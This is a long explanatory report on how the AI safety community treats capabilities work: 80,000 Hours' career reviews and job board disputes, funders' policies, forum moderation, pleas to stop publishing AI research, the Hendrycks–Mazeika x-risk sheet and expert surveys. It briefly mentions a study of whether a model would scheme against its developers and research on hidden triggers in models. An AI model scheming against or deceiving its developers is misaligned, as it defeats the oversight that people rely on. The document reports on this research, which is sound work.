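These objections come largely from people the stigma would hurt. Years earlier, an OpenAI employee had warned on the EA Forum that activism could damage the safety community's culture, citing people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT. He asked whether hacker culture could have grown up among people boycotting computers. A reader asked him to state his employer more prominently in the post, and recalled that he had come to like advertising much more after joining Google and disliked it again after leaving. Another pointed out that climate activists who refuse to fly are harder to dismiss as hypocrites, which is Miller's credibility argument applied to personal conduct.

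### Greenpeace and the standard of evidence

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, tried to separate enmity from hatred in *How to think about enemies*. He used Greenpeace as his example because he expected most of his readers to favour nuclear power and carbon markets, which it opposes. He defined an enemy as a group whose interests conflict with one's own for the foreseeable future, so that each side should be expected to work against the other. In his view, an enemy need not be evil or stupid, and one should oppose it within the law and one's own morals and negotiate where interests overlap. He complained that nice people can't hold all of these ideas at once. They see that Greenpeace's supporters are pleasant, conclude that it can't be an enemy, and lose to it.

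In the comments he applied this to AI, blaming the same reluctance for LessWrong's support of "three orgs racing to AGI". One reader objected first to the post's evidence. He said its only source for Greenpeace's position was a letter to Congress, mostly about fossil fuels, that more than 600 other organisations had also signed, and that Greenpeace might have accepted the letter as a compromise. He proposed that anyone who writes something likely to damage a real organisation's reputation should cite sources as a journalist would. He thought careless criticism of opponents harms nearly every group that argues about politics.

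Alfour called this a selective demand for rigour. If criticism needs citations and praise doesn't, a community will think too well of everybody, including the AI companies where its members have friends. The reader replied that he might well agree that LessWrong should be more negative about OpenAI, and that he wouldn't have voted the post down if it had attacked Greenpeace twice as hard with proper support. The reader was right about the Greenpeace letter, since better evidence was easy to find. Alfour's complaint is also fair, but a community can fix the asymmetry by asking for sources for praise of companies as well.

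They then argued about what "support" meant. Alfour pointed out that Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, to the investor Peter Thiel, and that Christiano had developed RLHF at OpenAI. He also cited an older LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's effect on the world, where the highest-voted answer advised people who take safety seriously to consider working there. The reader thought someone could give that advice and still believe OpenAI did harm overall. Carlsmith relied on the same distinction, between a company's overall effect and the value of working there, when he took a job at Anthropic. Alfour rejects it, arguing that a company racing to AGI will use all its research for capabilities, including whatever it labels as safety.

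Low standards can also make criticism harder to learn from. One reader of the long post about Anthropic's broken commitments agreed that somebody should collect the evidence, but thought the post was written to lower trust in the company rather than to find out what had happened. He wanted it to distinguish, for example, between times when a leader had deceived people and times when he had changed his mind. He acknowledged that this demand made criticism harder, and that the community had historically trusted the companies too much. Another participant replied that a system can have many good parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole.

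### Why sanctions are costly here

Miller's claim about friendship has some documentary support. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an EA Forum post about the company's links to effective altruism, reports that Amodei once shared a group house with Karnofsky and Christiano, when he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy. Many of Anthropic's early and senior employees have identified as effective altruists or worked for the movement's organisations. The post also reports that one member of the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shunning Anthropic's staff would therefore mean shunning some of the movement's own leaders.

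Financial ties to Anthropic complicate the dispute. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the main donors to AI safety, were early investors in the company. Tallinn has acknowledged that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it, though he denies that AI would have come much more slowly without him. Charities that hope for gifts of Anthropic shares have a reason not to condemn the employees who hold them. Karnofsky also has a financial stake in the company, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* includes a section on whether it biases him. One outside critic accused Open Philanthropy of being reluctant to fund people who try to stop the companies, and suspected that friendship between its leaders and Anthropic's was a bigger conflict of interest than the money.

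Independent researchers also need model access that only the companies can give. Greenblatt became a contractor at Anthropic to get the same access as its employees for a study of whether a model would scheme against its developers. He was bound by confidentiality but had signed nothing to stop him criticising the company. In 2025 he publicly objected that Anthropic had loosened a security requirement days before announcing that it had put the corresponding protections in place. So dependence on a company doesn't always silence a critic, but Greenblatt is well known, and a company could easily refuse the next applicant. Another safety researcher, who got early access to GPT-4, had to sign an agreement not to reveal that the access programme existed. OpenAI later released the participants from that agreement.

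People who shame others also risk their own standing, as Elmore did when she attacked Mechanize's founders. One commenter who liked some of Miller's work said he had broken too many norms of reasonable discussion, especially on Twitter, to be considered in good standing.

Even people who support a stigma on working at AI companies can be unsure how to apply it. One such participant in the debate with Miller had protested outside the companies' offices, once with his mother. He still wouldn't call most of their employees evil, partly because a false accusation of that kind does damage that an apology can't undo. He asked Miller to write a guide to dealing with friends who build these systems, so that he could take a firm moral stance without immediately ending all his friendships.

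## Job boards, career advice, funding and events

An organisation that gives career advice has to decide whether to recommend a job at OpenAI, while a friend of someone who takes one can avoid the subject. 80,000 Hours has made that decision publicly since at least 2023, and in that time its loose warning about capabilities work has become almost a rule. Funders, training programmes and conferences have put much less in writing.

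### The career review

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at the leading AI companies. Its verdict was "it's complicated", and that hasn't changed since. In the first edition, 80,000 Hours said it would prefer slower progress in capabilities, other things being equal, and called broadly advancing them "probably harmful". But it thought that many jobs that advance capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good, partly because people have a poor record of predicting which research will help safety, and partly because much of the work that makes a model more useful may not make it more dangerous.

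80,000 Hours' leniency towards junior jobs also fitted its view of career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and contacts from a job that help a person do more good later. It thought a beginner at a leading company would have hardly any effect on AI but would learn a great deal. In the rough model used earlier, even an average researcher brings AGI forward by only a few hours, which supports the first of these claims. But beginners who do well become senior engineers, and by then they may have shares in the company and friends who all work there. The review warned of this kind of drift and suggested saving enough to live on for six to twelve months.

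The first edition warned readers against only a few kinds of job. These included work on making very large models more efficient to train, as well as marketing, commercialisation and fundraising, which 80,000 Hours thought likely to add to the hype. It accepted even these for readers who felt "awesome" about the company. 80,000 Hours guessed that it was right to recommend some jobs that might harmfully advance capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind. When a forum reader pressed it to be more opinionated about which company was best, to help engineers choose an employer, it replied that it had no confident view.

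80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise the review, because the events of the previous year had made it more worried about the companies. In the new edition, published that August, it advised readers, as a rule of thumb, not to do work that has speeding up progress towards transformative AI as a primary effect. Transformative AI here means AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. 80,000 Hours called the rule "pretty reasonable" for as long as nobody knows how to build such AI safely, and said the rule applies in many cases but isn't always decisive. The new edition no longer included the reassurance about junior capabilities jobs, and its list of jobs to avoid now covered all research and engineering aimed at stronger models, as well as most business roles, from product design to operations.

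The new edition also described the jobs that it thought could reduce risk enough to justify working at a company that might be making things worse:

- technical safety research and engineering;
- some research and advocacy on how to govern AI;
- designing and carrying out the company's own safety policies;
- information security, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

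80,000 Hours guessed that security work is useful no matter how irresponsible the company is, and that communications work "very much isn't". In a footnote, it allowed that some supporting jobs might also be useful, such as an operations role that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

This is close to the "safety roles only" version of the norm, except that a reader who trusts a company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about them may still take a sales job there. Someone who joined Anthropic's sales team because they admired its leadership could therefore claim to have followed the advice, and a critic would have to argue about Anthropic instead of the job. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that some people think work that speeds up AI is never acceptable without a plan for making it safe, and pointed them to the arguments for a pause.

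In September 2026, the website still carried the August 2024 text. 80,000 Hours had updated a few details, such as the names of government institutes, but the review still described the leading companies "as of summer 2024", counted xAI as a contender, and said that safety jobs at these companies "often seem like really good opportunities". Only the job board shows what 80,000 Hours has come to think since then.

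### The dispute over the job board

For years the 80,000 Hours job board advertised its listings as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. In May 2023 a critic wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about some of them, including jobs for an IT support engineer and a full-stack software engineer at OpenAI, and for a product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic. He argued that most users would not know the companies' histories, and that engineers who found jobs through the board might do more to scale up AI than to make it safe. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, an engineering job that had come to look more focused on capabilities than it did in the advertisement 80,000 Hours first saw.

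Nine months later he published his email and complained that little else had changed. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that for some readers a job at one of these companies could be the best career step, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing them. This was consistent with the 2023 review. At this stage 80,000 Hours warned about capabilities work but had not made that warning a rule about which jobs to advertise.

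Another critic had assumed that every job on the board was there for its direct impact, then learned that some were listed for career capital and that the board didn't mark which. A poll he ran on Twitter suggested that many others hadn't known either. He accepted that it may sometimes be right to take a harmful job to do more good later, but thought it wrong to send *somebody else* into one without telling them. The head of the board rewrote its published explanations and promised to mark the organisations that 80,000 Hours most recommended, but said it was too hard to separate a job's direct impact from its career capital. By September 2023 the critic considered the matter mostly resolved.

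The largest dispute came in July 2024, when a post on the EA Forum and LessWrong asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. The writer cited OpenAI's broken promise to its safety team, its secret agreements with departing staff, and accounts of Altman misleading the company's directors. He thought that working there usefully took unusual skill and knowledge of the company, and that a job board is a poor way to find people who have them, though he didn't claim that nobody should work there. He also wanted OpenAI out of the organisation fair at EA Global, effective altruism's main conference series. He thought Anthropic's job listings should be removed too, but found that case less clear.

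He wanted effective altruists to stop recruiting for OpenAI for free, which would penalize the company without condemning any employee. He considered offering OpenAI a way to regain good standing but could think of few credible ones. An apology from Altman would mean little to him, and he thought OpenAI could set up a new safety team just for show. He would reassess the company if Altman left.

The manager of the board replied that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety, but that a listing was not an endorsement of the organisation. After the news stories about OpenAI, the board had cut its listings there to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI advertised. He defended listing the security jobs by arguing that even if OpenAI was reckless, it would want to keep its models from leaking to competitors, and the world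 would be better off if it succeeded.

It was harder for 80,000 Hours to tell whether a job with a safety title was really a safety job. The critic thought there was a 60% chance that one of the listed jobs, a research position in "Alignment Science", was really a capabilities job. He had some grounds for this. According to the advertisement, applicants should want AI systems to stay under human control, but should also be eager to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". The manager thought that the description of the team made the job's purpose clear, and he didn't expect such descriptions to be straightforward lies. He would stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its goals to put less weight on safety.

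A team could fail that test, but it is lenient. A team can publish research labelled as safety that mostly makes models more capable, and Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with general capability. The board's reviewers also normally spend less than a minute on each job of a familiar type at a familiar organisation, according to the selection rules 80,000 Hours had published by June 2026.

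One participant pointed out that OpenAI is the most publicised AI company in the world, so anybody who would do good safety work there already knows about it. A listing could still push a hesitant reader into applying, because it implies that 80,000 Hours approves. Another participant wanted to split the board into one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours would endorse and another for every job that might be useful. A third opposed leaving jobs out for the sake of appearances. He preferred to list them with blunt warnings, and compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its task if it can't give a bad rating. He gave the example of FTX, where many people had trusted effective altruists' good opinion of the founder and suffered when the company collapsed in 2022.

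On LessWrong, a woman who builds local AI safety groups went further and said she was considering a boycott of 80,000 Hours. She would stop linking to it and advise people not to trust it until it put warning labels on the listings, and she planned to recommend that other organisers do the same. Some readers thought this would make 80,000 Hours defensive, though one of them also felt the community had been far too warm towards OpenAI and might need the escalation. She replied that she had raised the problem with 80,000 Hours before and had given up on being heard. She had also claimed that OpenAI's whole safety team had quit, but corrected this when she learned it was wrong.

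80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on its job board but changed its description of the company. In early July it called OpenAI a "leading" company and said that it recommended specific positions there. About a month later it called OpenAI a "frontier" company, said only that it posted specific positions, and pointed readers to its concerns about doing harm by working at such companies. These edits followed suggestions from critics in the thread, so the public criticism evidently had some effect. It probably had less effect on the decision to list a narrower range of OpenAI jobs, which the manager said he had made in response to the news, before the post appeared.

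The complaints continued when 80,000 Hours announced its YouTube channel, AI in Context. A commenter objected that the organization's job board listed dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and not only in safety. A staff member asked which ones he meant, since the policy was now not to post capabilities jobs at frontier companies. The commenter's main argument was that if nobody can align a superintelligence, all safety research at companies trying to build one only creates a false sense of security. Only removing those companies from the board would satisfy someone who believes this.

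The staff member said that 80,000 Hours would not post a job it thought harmful on balance in the hope that its applicant would do less harm than someone else, because that would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also would not post a job in which a person could do good only by doing the work badly. But it might post one in which the average recruit would make the world worse, if it expected the board's users to do better than average.

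In August 2026, the critic who had said in 2023 that the matter was mostly resolved added a note to his old post saying the board looked misleading to him again. He gave no examples. He had originally complained that the board mixed different kinds of jobs without labeling them, and the rules 80,000 Hours published in June 2026 still allowed it to list jobs mainly for the career capital they offer.

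### What the boards list now

80,000 Hours' job board now explicitly excludes capabilities jobs at the frontier companies. Its *OpenAI* page listed 30 jobs in March 2026, all in safety, policy or security. 80,000 Hours wrote that it had concerns about OpenAI's record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. It still listed the 30 because OpenAI might build AGI within a decade, in which case safety and security work there could be extremely important.

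In November 2026, 80,000 Hours' page *Anthropic* listed 38 jobs under the same restriction, with a harsher warning. It told readers that the frontier companies were "gambling with our future" by racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. It advised readers to take a safety job at such a company only if they had a confident case that it would help safety more than the alternatives, and only after other people had examined that case. The 2024 review had instead presented these jobs as good opportunities that called for care.

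Neither page stops anybody from finding a capabilities job, and readers can find the company's full list through the OpenAI page. The restriction mainly signals what 80,000 Hours is willing to be associated with. That is still useful evidence for Bicchieri's purposes, because thousands of people who have never read LessWrong can see from the board that a respected organisation expects them to stay out of capabilities work.

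Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* seems to present jobs at AI companies more favorably than 80,000 Hours does. In June 2026, it advertised a $325,000 job on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from the company's models, and gave the job's route to impact as "Direct high impact on an important cause". In September, it gave the same label to a job at Anthropic that involved attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Both jobs would pass 80,000 Hours' test for the type of work, but 80,000 Hours now wants applicants to demonstrate the high impact that the *Opportunities Board* claims for these jobs.

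### Appeals to people already inside

80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. In 2026 it began to address those companies' employees directly. In *What should you do next?*, it asks visitors whether they have, or expect to have soon, a research, engineering, policy or operations job at a frontier company. It tells those who answer yes that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon", and it promotes its advising service. It does not distinguish between safety and capabilities staff.

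It gives three examples of people who used such influence at OpenAI. Some current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in return. The other two, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, had left. Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Unlike Miller, 80,000 Hours doesn't demand shame or a public confession from the staff it offers to help.

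80,000 Hours was blunter in its newsletter. On 22 October, according to its *Archive* (2026), Wiblin asked "AI lab staff" whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement or keep it from going disastrously wrong. If it wasn't, he said, they should "move immediately". Even a safety researcher who already had one of the approved jobs could fail that test. Twelve days later Wiblin published his call for more staff to object loudly and sometimes resign. In between, the newsletter ran a piece titled *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, so 80,000 Hours doesn't seem to regard employees' choices as a substitute for regulation.

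80,000 Hours still engages with people who build AI models. During the 2024 dispute, one commenter wanted its podcast to stop interviewing OpenAI staff. Another replied that an invitation only shows that the hosts find a guest interesting. A third objected that 80,000 Hours sends its questions in advance and lets guests remove answers, so a company's publicists could shape the interview. Its job board's page for Anthropic still links to an interview with the company's head of training, whose job is capabilities work by almost any definition.

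### Funders, training programmes and conferences

Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, appears to have published a rule barring grantees from capabilities work or from later taking jobs at AI companies. Such a rule could influence safety organisations far more than a forum comment could, because many of them depend on a few donors. Without one, Barnett could answer critics of Mechanize by saying that, as far as he knew, Epoch's grant had no condition about slowing AI.

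Grant-makers may still apply the norm privately, by rejecting individual applications that look too much like capabilities work. Outsiders seldom see these rejections, so the lack of a published rule is only weak evidence about what funders actually do. Without a published rule, though, applicants can't know in advance which projects are too close to capabilities work, and nobody can hold a funder to a stated limit.

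Coefficient Giving would find it awkward to adopt a strict rule against working at frontier companies. In a footnote to its career review, 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't prove that anyone has suppressed a rule, and 80,000 Hours has still accused Anthropic and its rivals of gambling with everyone's future.

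MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors, and EA Global also appear to have no public rule on capabilities work. Without such a rule, one would expect attendees like those the forum user complained about meeting at community events in about 2022. Removing OpenAI from EA Global's organisation fair, as was requested, would have excluded the company's stall but still let its employees attend.

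The clearest case of an organisation acting on these worries at a physical venue came in 2023, when Habryka's organisation closed the Lightcone offices, a shared workspace for people in the rationalist and AI safety communities. Among his reasons, he wrote that the communities' ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world without them. He also worried that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders, whose character he could judge only slightly better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders. Closing the offices was a much blunter measure than a rule excluding capabilities researchers, since the safety researchers who worked there lost their workspace too.

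## Forum moderation and the publication of capabilities-relevant work

LessWrong and the EA Forum have no published rule against posts that could help someone build more powerful AI. Moderators have kept their powers vague enough to let them act against such a post, but there is no clear public record that they have done so. Most of the restraint comes from readers who downvote or complain and from writers who keep their ideas private.

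### What moderators may remove

The closest thing to a rule against posting capabilities work is a line in the EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which lists "Information hazards that concern us" among the things that moderators discourage and may delete or edit out. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* page, which takes the idea from a 2011 paper by Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A trick that made large models much cheaper to train would fit this definition, as would instructions for making a pathogen, and the guide doesn't explain which hazards concern the moderators. The moderators describe themselves as "pretty light on moderation" and promise to tell authors when they remove something. They have also explained some decisions in public. After a ban over material that seemed to advocate serious harm, three moderators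 who had no part in the original decision reviewed it and published their reasoning, beginning with whether the rule itself made sense. If moderators had removed a post for advancing capabilities, they might well have left a similar public record.

LessWrong's moderators allow themselves, "to a very limited degree", to remove material that seriously threatens the site's long-term values, mission and culture. Asked what that meant, a member of the team replied that he expected such removals to be extremely rare and didn't want people to worry about them, even when writing something controversial. The team had not promised never to delete anything, because it could imagine cases in which it would regret the promise. It later thought it could handle most of these cases by unlisting a post, so that only people with a link would find it. Outsiders could easily miss an unlisting, so the lack of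 known cases is weaker evidence than it seems. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research where only approved members can post. That site does not appear to have its own capabilities rule.

LessWrong also publishes a moderation log. Ten entries from about July 2024 record deleted comments, and only three give a reason. One of those three comments was a duplicate, and commenters deleted the other two themselves. None of the ten entries mentions capabilities, but the sample is small and seven of the deletions are unexplained, so these entries can't show whether moderators remove comments for discussing capabilities.

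The rapid growth of interest in AI did not lead to an obvious rule on publishing capabilities-relevant work either. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, from spring 2023, the LessWrong team expected to tighten its standards because many newcomers wanted to discuss AI without having adopted the site's habits of argument. Its stated concern was the quality of discussion. LessWrong's later policy on machine-written posts leans towards publication. It allows an AI agent with something important for humanity to submit it without a human collaborator, even if someone would prefer to keep it secret. An agent that can't tell whether its information would make the world better or worse should contact a moderator.

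LessWrong's moderators also have a well-known reason to be careful with deletion. In 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a post by a user called Roko, who had argued that a future AI might punish people who knew that it could exist but didn't help to create it. The post wasn't about making models more capable, but its deletion showed how secrecy can make people curious. One user later concluded that more people had read the argument than if Yudkowsky had left it alone. According to that user, Yudkowsky also came to see the deletion as a mistake. A deleted capabilities idea would probably attract even more interest, because readers who suspected that moderators had suppressed a useful training method would have a commercial reason to look for it.

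In 2012, Yudkowsky wrote down his informal rules in a post called *meta deletion policy*, which included a clause on information hazards. His example was an episode of *Pokémon* whose flashing lights sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital, some of them after news programmes replayed the flashes. One reader observed that the policy let Yudkowsky delete something simply because he said so, which made the other clauses mostly redundant. The vague clauses that both forums have now also leave removals to the moderators' discretion. They would permit moderators to remove a post over capabilities concerns, but they don't help a writer predict whether that will happen.

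### Votes

Readers can make a post less visible without a moderator, because both forums use scores to decide what appears prominently. On LessWrong, a low score can also limit how often someone may post. One user who had written about capitalism and human extinction complained that his score would keep him from posting again until the following Monday.

It is hard to document a clear case of readers downvoting a post because it might speed up AI. The EA Forum keeps votes private, normally even from its administrators, and its guide asks readers not to cast a strong downvote merely because they disagree. Barnett's defence of Mechanize fell to a score of minus one in 2025, but it justified a company and revealed no technical secrets. Votes can also mean something other than approval. In May 2024, a commenter upvoted a post asking people to stop publishing AI research, even though he rejected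 its conclusion, because he thought the attitude was pervasive in these circles and wanted people to argue about it in public.

### The plea to stop publishing

That post, which appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, sets out the strictest version of the norm. The writer argued that almost any idea or result about AI could do harm if it spread, and that alignment researchers should share such things only in private with people they trust. Because no good system for private sharing existed, the writer advised them to keep their work to themselves, or, if they found that too difficult, to stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a computer game. The writer made an exception for posts that improved readers' judgement or persuaded capabilities researchers to stop.

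The writer argued that researchers need to solve alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence, not necessarily as fast as possible. A paper therefore helps only if it speeds up alignment more than capabilities. Suppose alignment researchers need ten more years and AGI is nine years away. A paper that saves them six months but brings AGI three months closer narrows the gap from twelve months to nine. If it saves them only one month, the gap widens to fourteen.

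Nobody knows these two numbers for a real paper, so the writer gave reasons to assume the worst. Many more people work on capabilities, and they have more money and computing power to exploit an idea. Alignment requires more work that has to be done in sequence, and a small change can make an aligned design unaligned. The writer also guessed that people who choose alignment tend to be more rational, and are therefore more likely to have had the useful ideas already. The last reason is the weakest, because it assumes that researchers with good judgement about danger also have good technical insight.

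The writer thought that even a small contribution to the risk was wrong, and that each person who kept quiet would lower the risk whatever everyone else did. Soares defends refusing capabilities jobs in the same way.

The LessWrong copy drew about 60 comments. One reader called the request undignified. He thought that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people can't think well under "paranoid secrecy". He had been studying the basics of deep learning and had published a couple of posts about what he learned. He believed they had left his readers slightly better informed.

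Another commenter told him that those posts did more harm than good, though they were far from the worst examples. The critic wanted him to keep working but to discuss it only in private messages, and warned that with so little time left, a mistake could take away the world's last two days. This is a rare documented case of one forum user asking another by name to stop publishing. The posts were introductory material rather than a new method for training models, and it is hard to see how they could have had a measurable effect.

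The first reader also asked for a clearer boundary. He agreed that it was bad to declare a goal of building AGI while dismissing the danger, but asked about people who build music generators or model how primates see, and whether Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should have published. He wanted critics to name the kinds of work they wanted less of, because a line around "trusted alignment researchers" is easy to draw in one's own favour. He wasn't arguing that these questions made caution absurd.

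Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered a more sympathetic version of the plea. He distinguished getting an AI to do what its user wants in the short term from making it safe when it is powerful. He thought progress on the first mostly makes the world slightly worse, because companies are most likely to use it to build dangerous systems sooner, and because profitable products attract investment that ignores the risk of extinction. So indifference on his part can't explain why the site has no rule. He shares much of the fear, but LessWrong still hosts research that he thinks may do some harm.

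### How much a published idea helps

Two commenters with machine-learning research experience thought the writer had overestimated how easily ideas spread. One pointed out that ideas for better AI are plentiful, but knowledge of which ones work is scarce. Researchers ignore most ideas, and a newcomer needs strong experimental evidence or a reputation for being right to win them over. He added that people who study alignment strategy benefit from understanding how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI, and that fear of even thinking about the subject did more damage than fear of publishing.

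The other commenter, who had softened his position over the previous year, said that some techniques that became standard, such as the training algorithm Adam, succeeded for reasons different from the ones their inventors gave, while many elegant ideas about Bayesian neural networks turned out to be useless. Because so much is secret, people outside the leading companies can't easily see where the frontier is and may overrate their own discoveries. If they are also too frightened to test an idea, they never find out that it doesn't work. He did see a case for silence when a researcher has found something like a more efficient way to use chips and has confirmed it with experiments. He also thought that some work labelled alignment was basically capabilities research, and that perhaps the people doing it should stop.

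His test is more useful than the blanket plea because a researcher can apply it without guessing at the future of AI. A company can use a tested efficiency gain right away, but somebody still has to spend time and computing power on an untested speculation. The test misses ideas that are valuable mainly because they draw attention to a neglected direction, and those ideas were a particular concern in the plea.

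*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that secrecy also makes safety research worse and widens its rift with the rest of AI research. Byrnes added in his reply that if alignment researchers publish only some of their findings, they may withhold the essential ones, and everyone else could be working hard from an incomplete picture.

### Waiting until others publish

Byrnes's habit of holding back an important idea until someone else publishes it is a compromise between silence and openness. He can keep thinking about the idea in the meantime, and if it turns out to be false, he has saved other people the trouble of reading it.

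The compromise works best when the wait is short. If someone else would publish within six months, alignment researchers lose at most six months of open discussion. But leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, so one of them could use an idea for years before anyone published it. Byrnes would then be withholding the idea from safety researchers when the people he worried about already had it. The 2024 plea implies the opposite objection, that the compromise is too permissive. It argues that an idea is never simply "out there", because each further mention brings it to more people, so even repeating published work can do harm.

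Others have proposed limiting who can read such work. Soares supports interpretability research but has encouraged researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, advised interpretability researchers to prefer safer topics or to share riskier results only with selected people. MIRI went furthest, deciding in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default. These policies depend on a circle of trusted readers, which a student who has just started posting on LessWrong does not have.

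In 2023 Soares also suggested that DeepMind had deliberately drawn less attention to its work since about 2016, for example when its AlphaStar system learned to play the video game *StarCraft II*, and he called this a prosocial move. He was guessing at the company's motive.

### A form for authors

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), the machine-learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a questionnaire for safety researchers to show that their work did more than make models smarter. They compared two new models that both score better on a safety measure than an existing model. The first is no more capable than the existing model, and the second is more capable. They thought only the first was a clear gain, because greater intelligence can help a system avoid mistakes or help it do damage.

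They recommended that researchers measure their work's effects on both safety and capabilities. An author who proposes a better way to detect unusual inputs, for example, should also check whether the method raises accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They were suspicious of research that trains models on user preferences, because users prefer smarter models, and of work on truthfulness that mainly raises accuracy.

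Their "x-risk sheet" (short for existential risk) has 15 questions that an author can answer in an appendix. Six deal with the balance between safety and capabilities:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How might it hasten general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks?
- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or recursive self-improvement?
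- Does general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predict the skill that it studies?
- Does it advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of advancing them?

The last four are boxes to tick. None of the 15 questions is about whether the author should withhold the paper, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that no single answer is decisive. They didn't regard capabilities research as wrong, and wanted safety and capabilities researchers to cooperate, with safety researchers making sure their own work shifted the balance toward safety. Their sheet is therefore compatible with Soares's exemption for alignment researchers, but researchers who fill it in have to explain the side effects they regret.

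Their sample answers show how much discretion an author has. For a paper on anomaly detection (detecting unusual inputs or behaviour), they conceded a small chance that the field would lead to better ways of choosing training data. For a method that finds hidden triggers in a model, they said that reliable tools might make armies more willing to use AI in weapons, then argued that armies would want such weapons anyway. For a mathematical paper showing that optimal agents tend to seek power, they answered the question about hastening the danger with "N/A". Authors who fill in the sheet are judging their own work, and Christiano's dispute with his critic over RLHF shows how much two well-informed people can disagree about such effects.

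Some authors did complete the sheet. Hou and Green (2023) included one in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, a paper about how the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world fit together. They answered that their framework could speed up AI only in the way any comprehensive model of society might. The answer is honest, but the question was hardly worth asking about a paper that introduced no new technique. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering the internal states of language models, also included a sheet. The questions mattered more there, since a method for controlling a model can also make it more useful. But Hendrycks co-wrote that paper, so it is little evidence of how widely the sheet had spread.

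The sheet seems to have become rare since then. There is no clear example from 2025 or 2026, though a few could easily go unnoticed without a systematic count. Recent safety papers still report general ability, but often to reassure readers that safety training has not reduced it. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), on models that handle images and text, reports that its method lowered scores on a visual mathematics test by about 2.4%. It compares this favourably with rival safety methods, whose average losses on general tests were about 5% to 10%.

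*SafeWork-R1* (2025) goes further and presents joint improvement as the aim. Its model became both safer and more capable than the model it was built from, in line with what its developers call the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety and capability should rise together, as along a diagonal line on a graph. Hendrycks and Mazeika would have classed the same result as a safety gain with a capabilities externality, and would have asked how much of the safety gain came from the model being more capable.

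## Surveys of community opinion

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of the AI safety community whether they would take a capabilities job, or think less of a friend who did. The evidence comes from small groups of selected experts, an opt-in questionnaire for readers of two forums, and some quick online polls.

### The experts behind the career review

80,000 Hours based its review of jobs at frontier AI companies partly on three surveys of people it considered experts. It published one of them in full as *Anonymous advice*. For that survey, it chose the 22 people it thought best informed, knowing that their views differed, and asked them to answer in writing whether someone who wants to help prevent an AI catastrophe should "be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities, or steer clear of them". Eleven replied, probably in 2022, since one mentions attendance at a conference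 held in December 2021 and another seems to write before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

The eleven people 80,000 Hours asked about capabilities jobs fall roughly into three groups. Four advised staying out by default, five thought the jobs were often worth taking, and two said it depended on the project or on the person's precautions. These proportions are weak evidence about the wider community, because 80,000 Hours chose people for their range of views. All four who advised staying out allowed exceptions, which is more informative.

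One of the four wrote that the main effect of capabilities work is to hasten "the destruction of everything", and that this outweighs any inside knowledge or influence a worried employee might gain. The respondent answered the common claim that serious alignment work has to wait for more capable models with the example of a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. If humanity survives for only five years after AGI arrives, researchers can solve half of the problem in that time. They must solve the other half beforehand, which takes ten years, and anyone who brings AGI closer leaves them less time to do it. The respondent would still accept capabilities work inside a secretive team that understood the danger and could recognise an unsafe system. But if several teams believe this about themselves, the most wrongly optimistic one decides what happens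 to everyone.

Another strict respondent cared most about publication, and wrote "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." This person would accept a job at a company that keeps its research private, doesn't push the frontier and doesn't excite newcomers into joining the field. A third argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps both by buying time and by using it, and called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI on the grounds that better models would help alignment research or that the friendlier companies ought to win. The fourth wrote that some capabilities research is worth it for a big payoff but that people should be sceptical by default.

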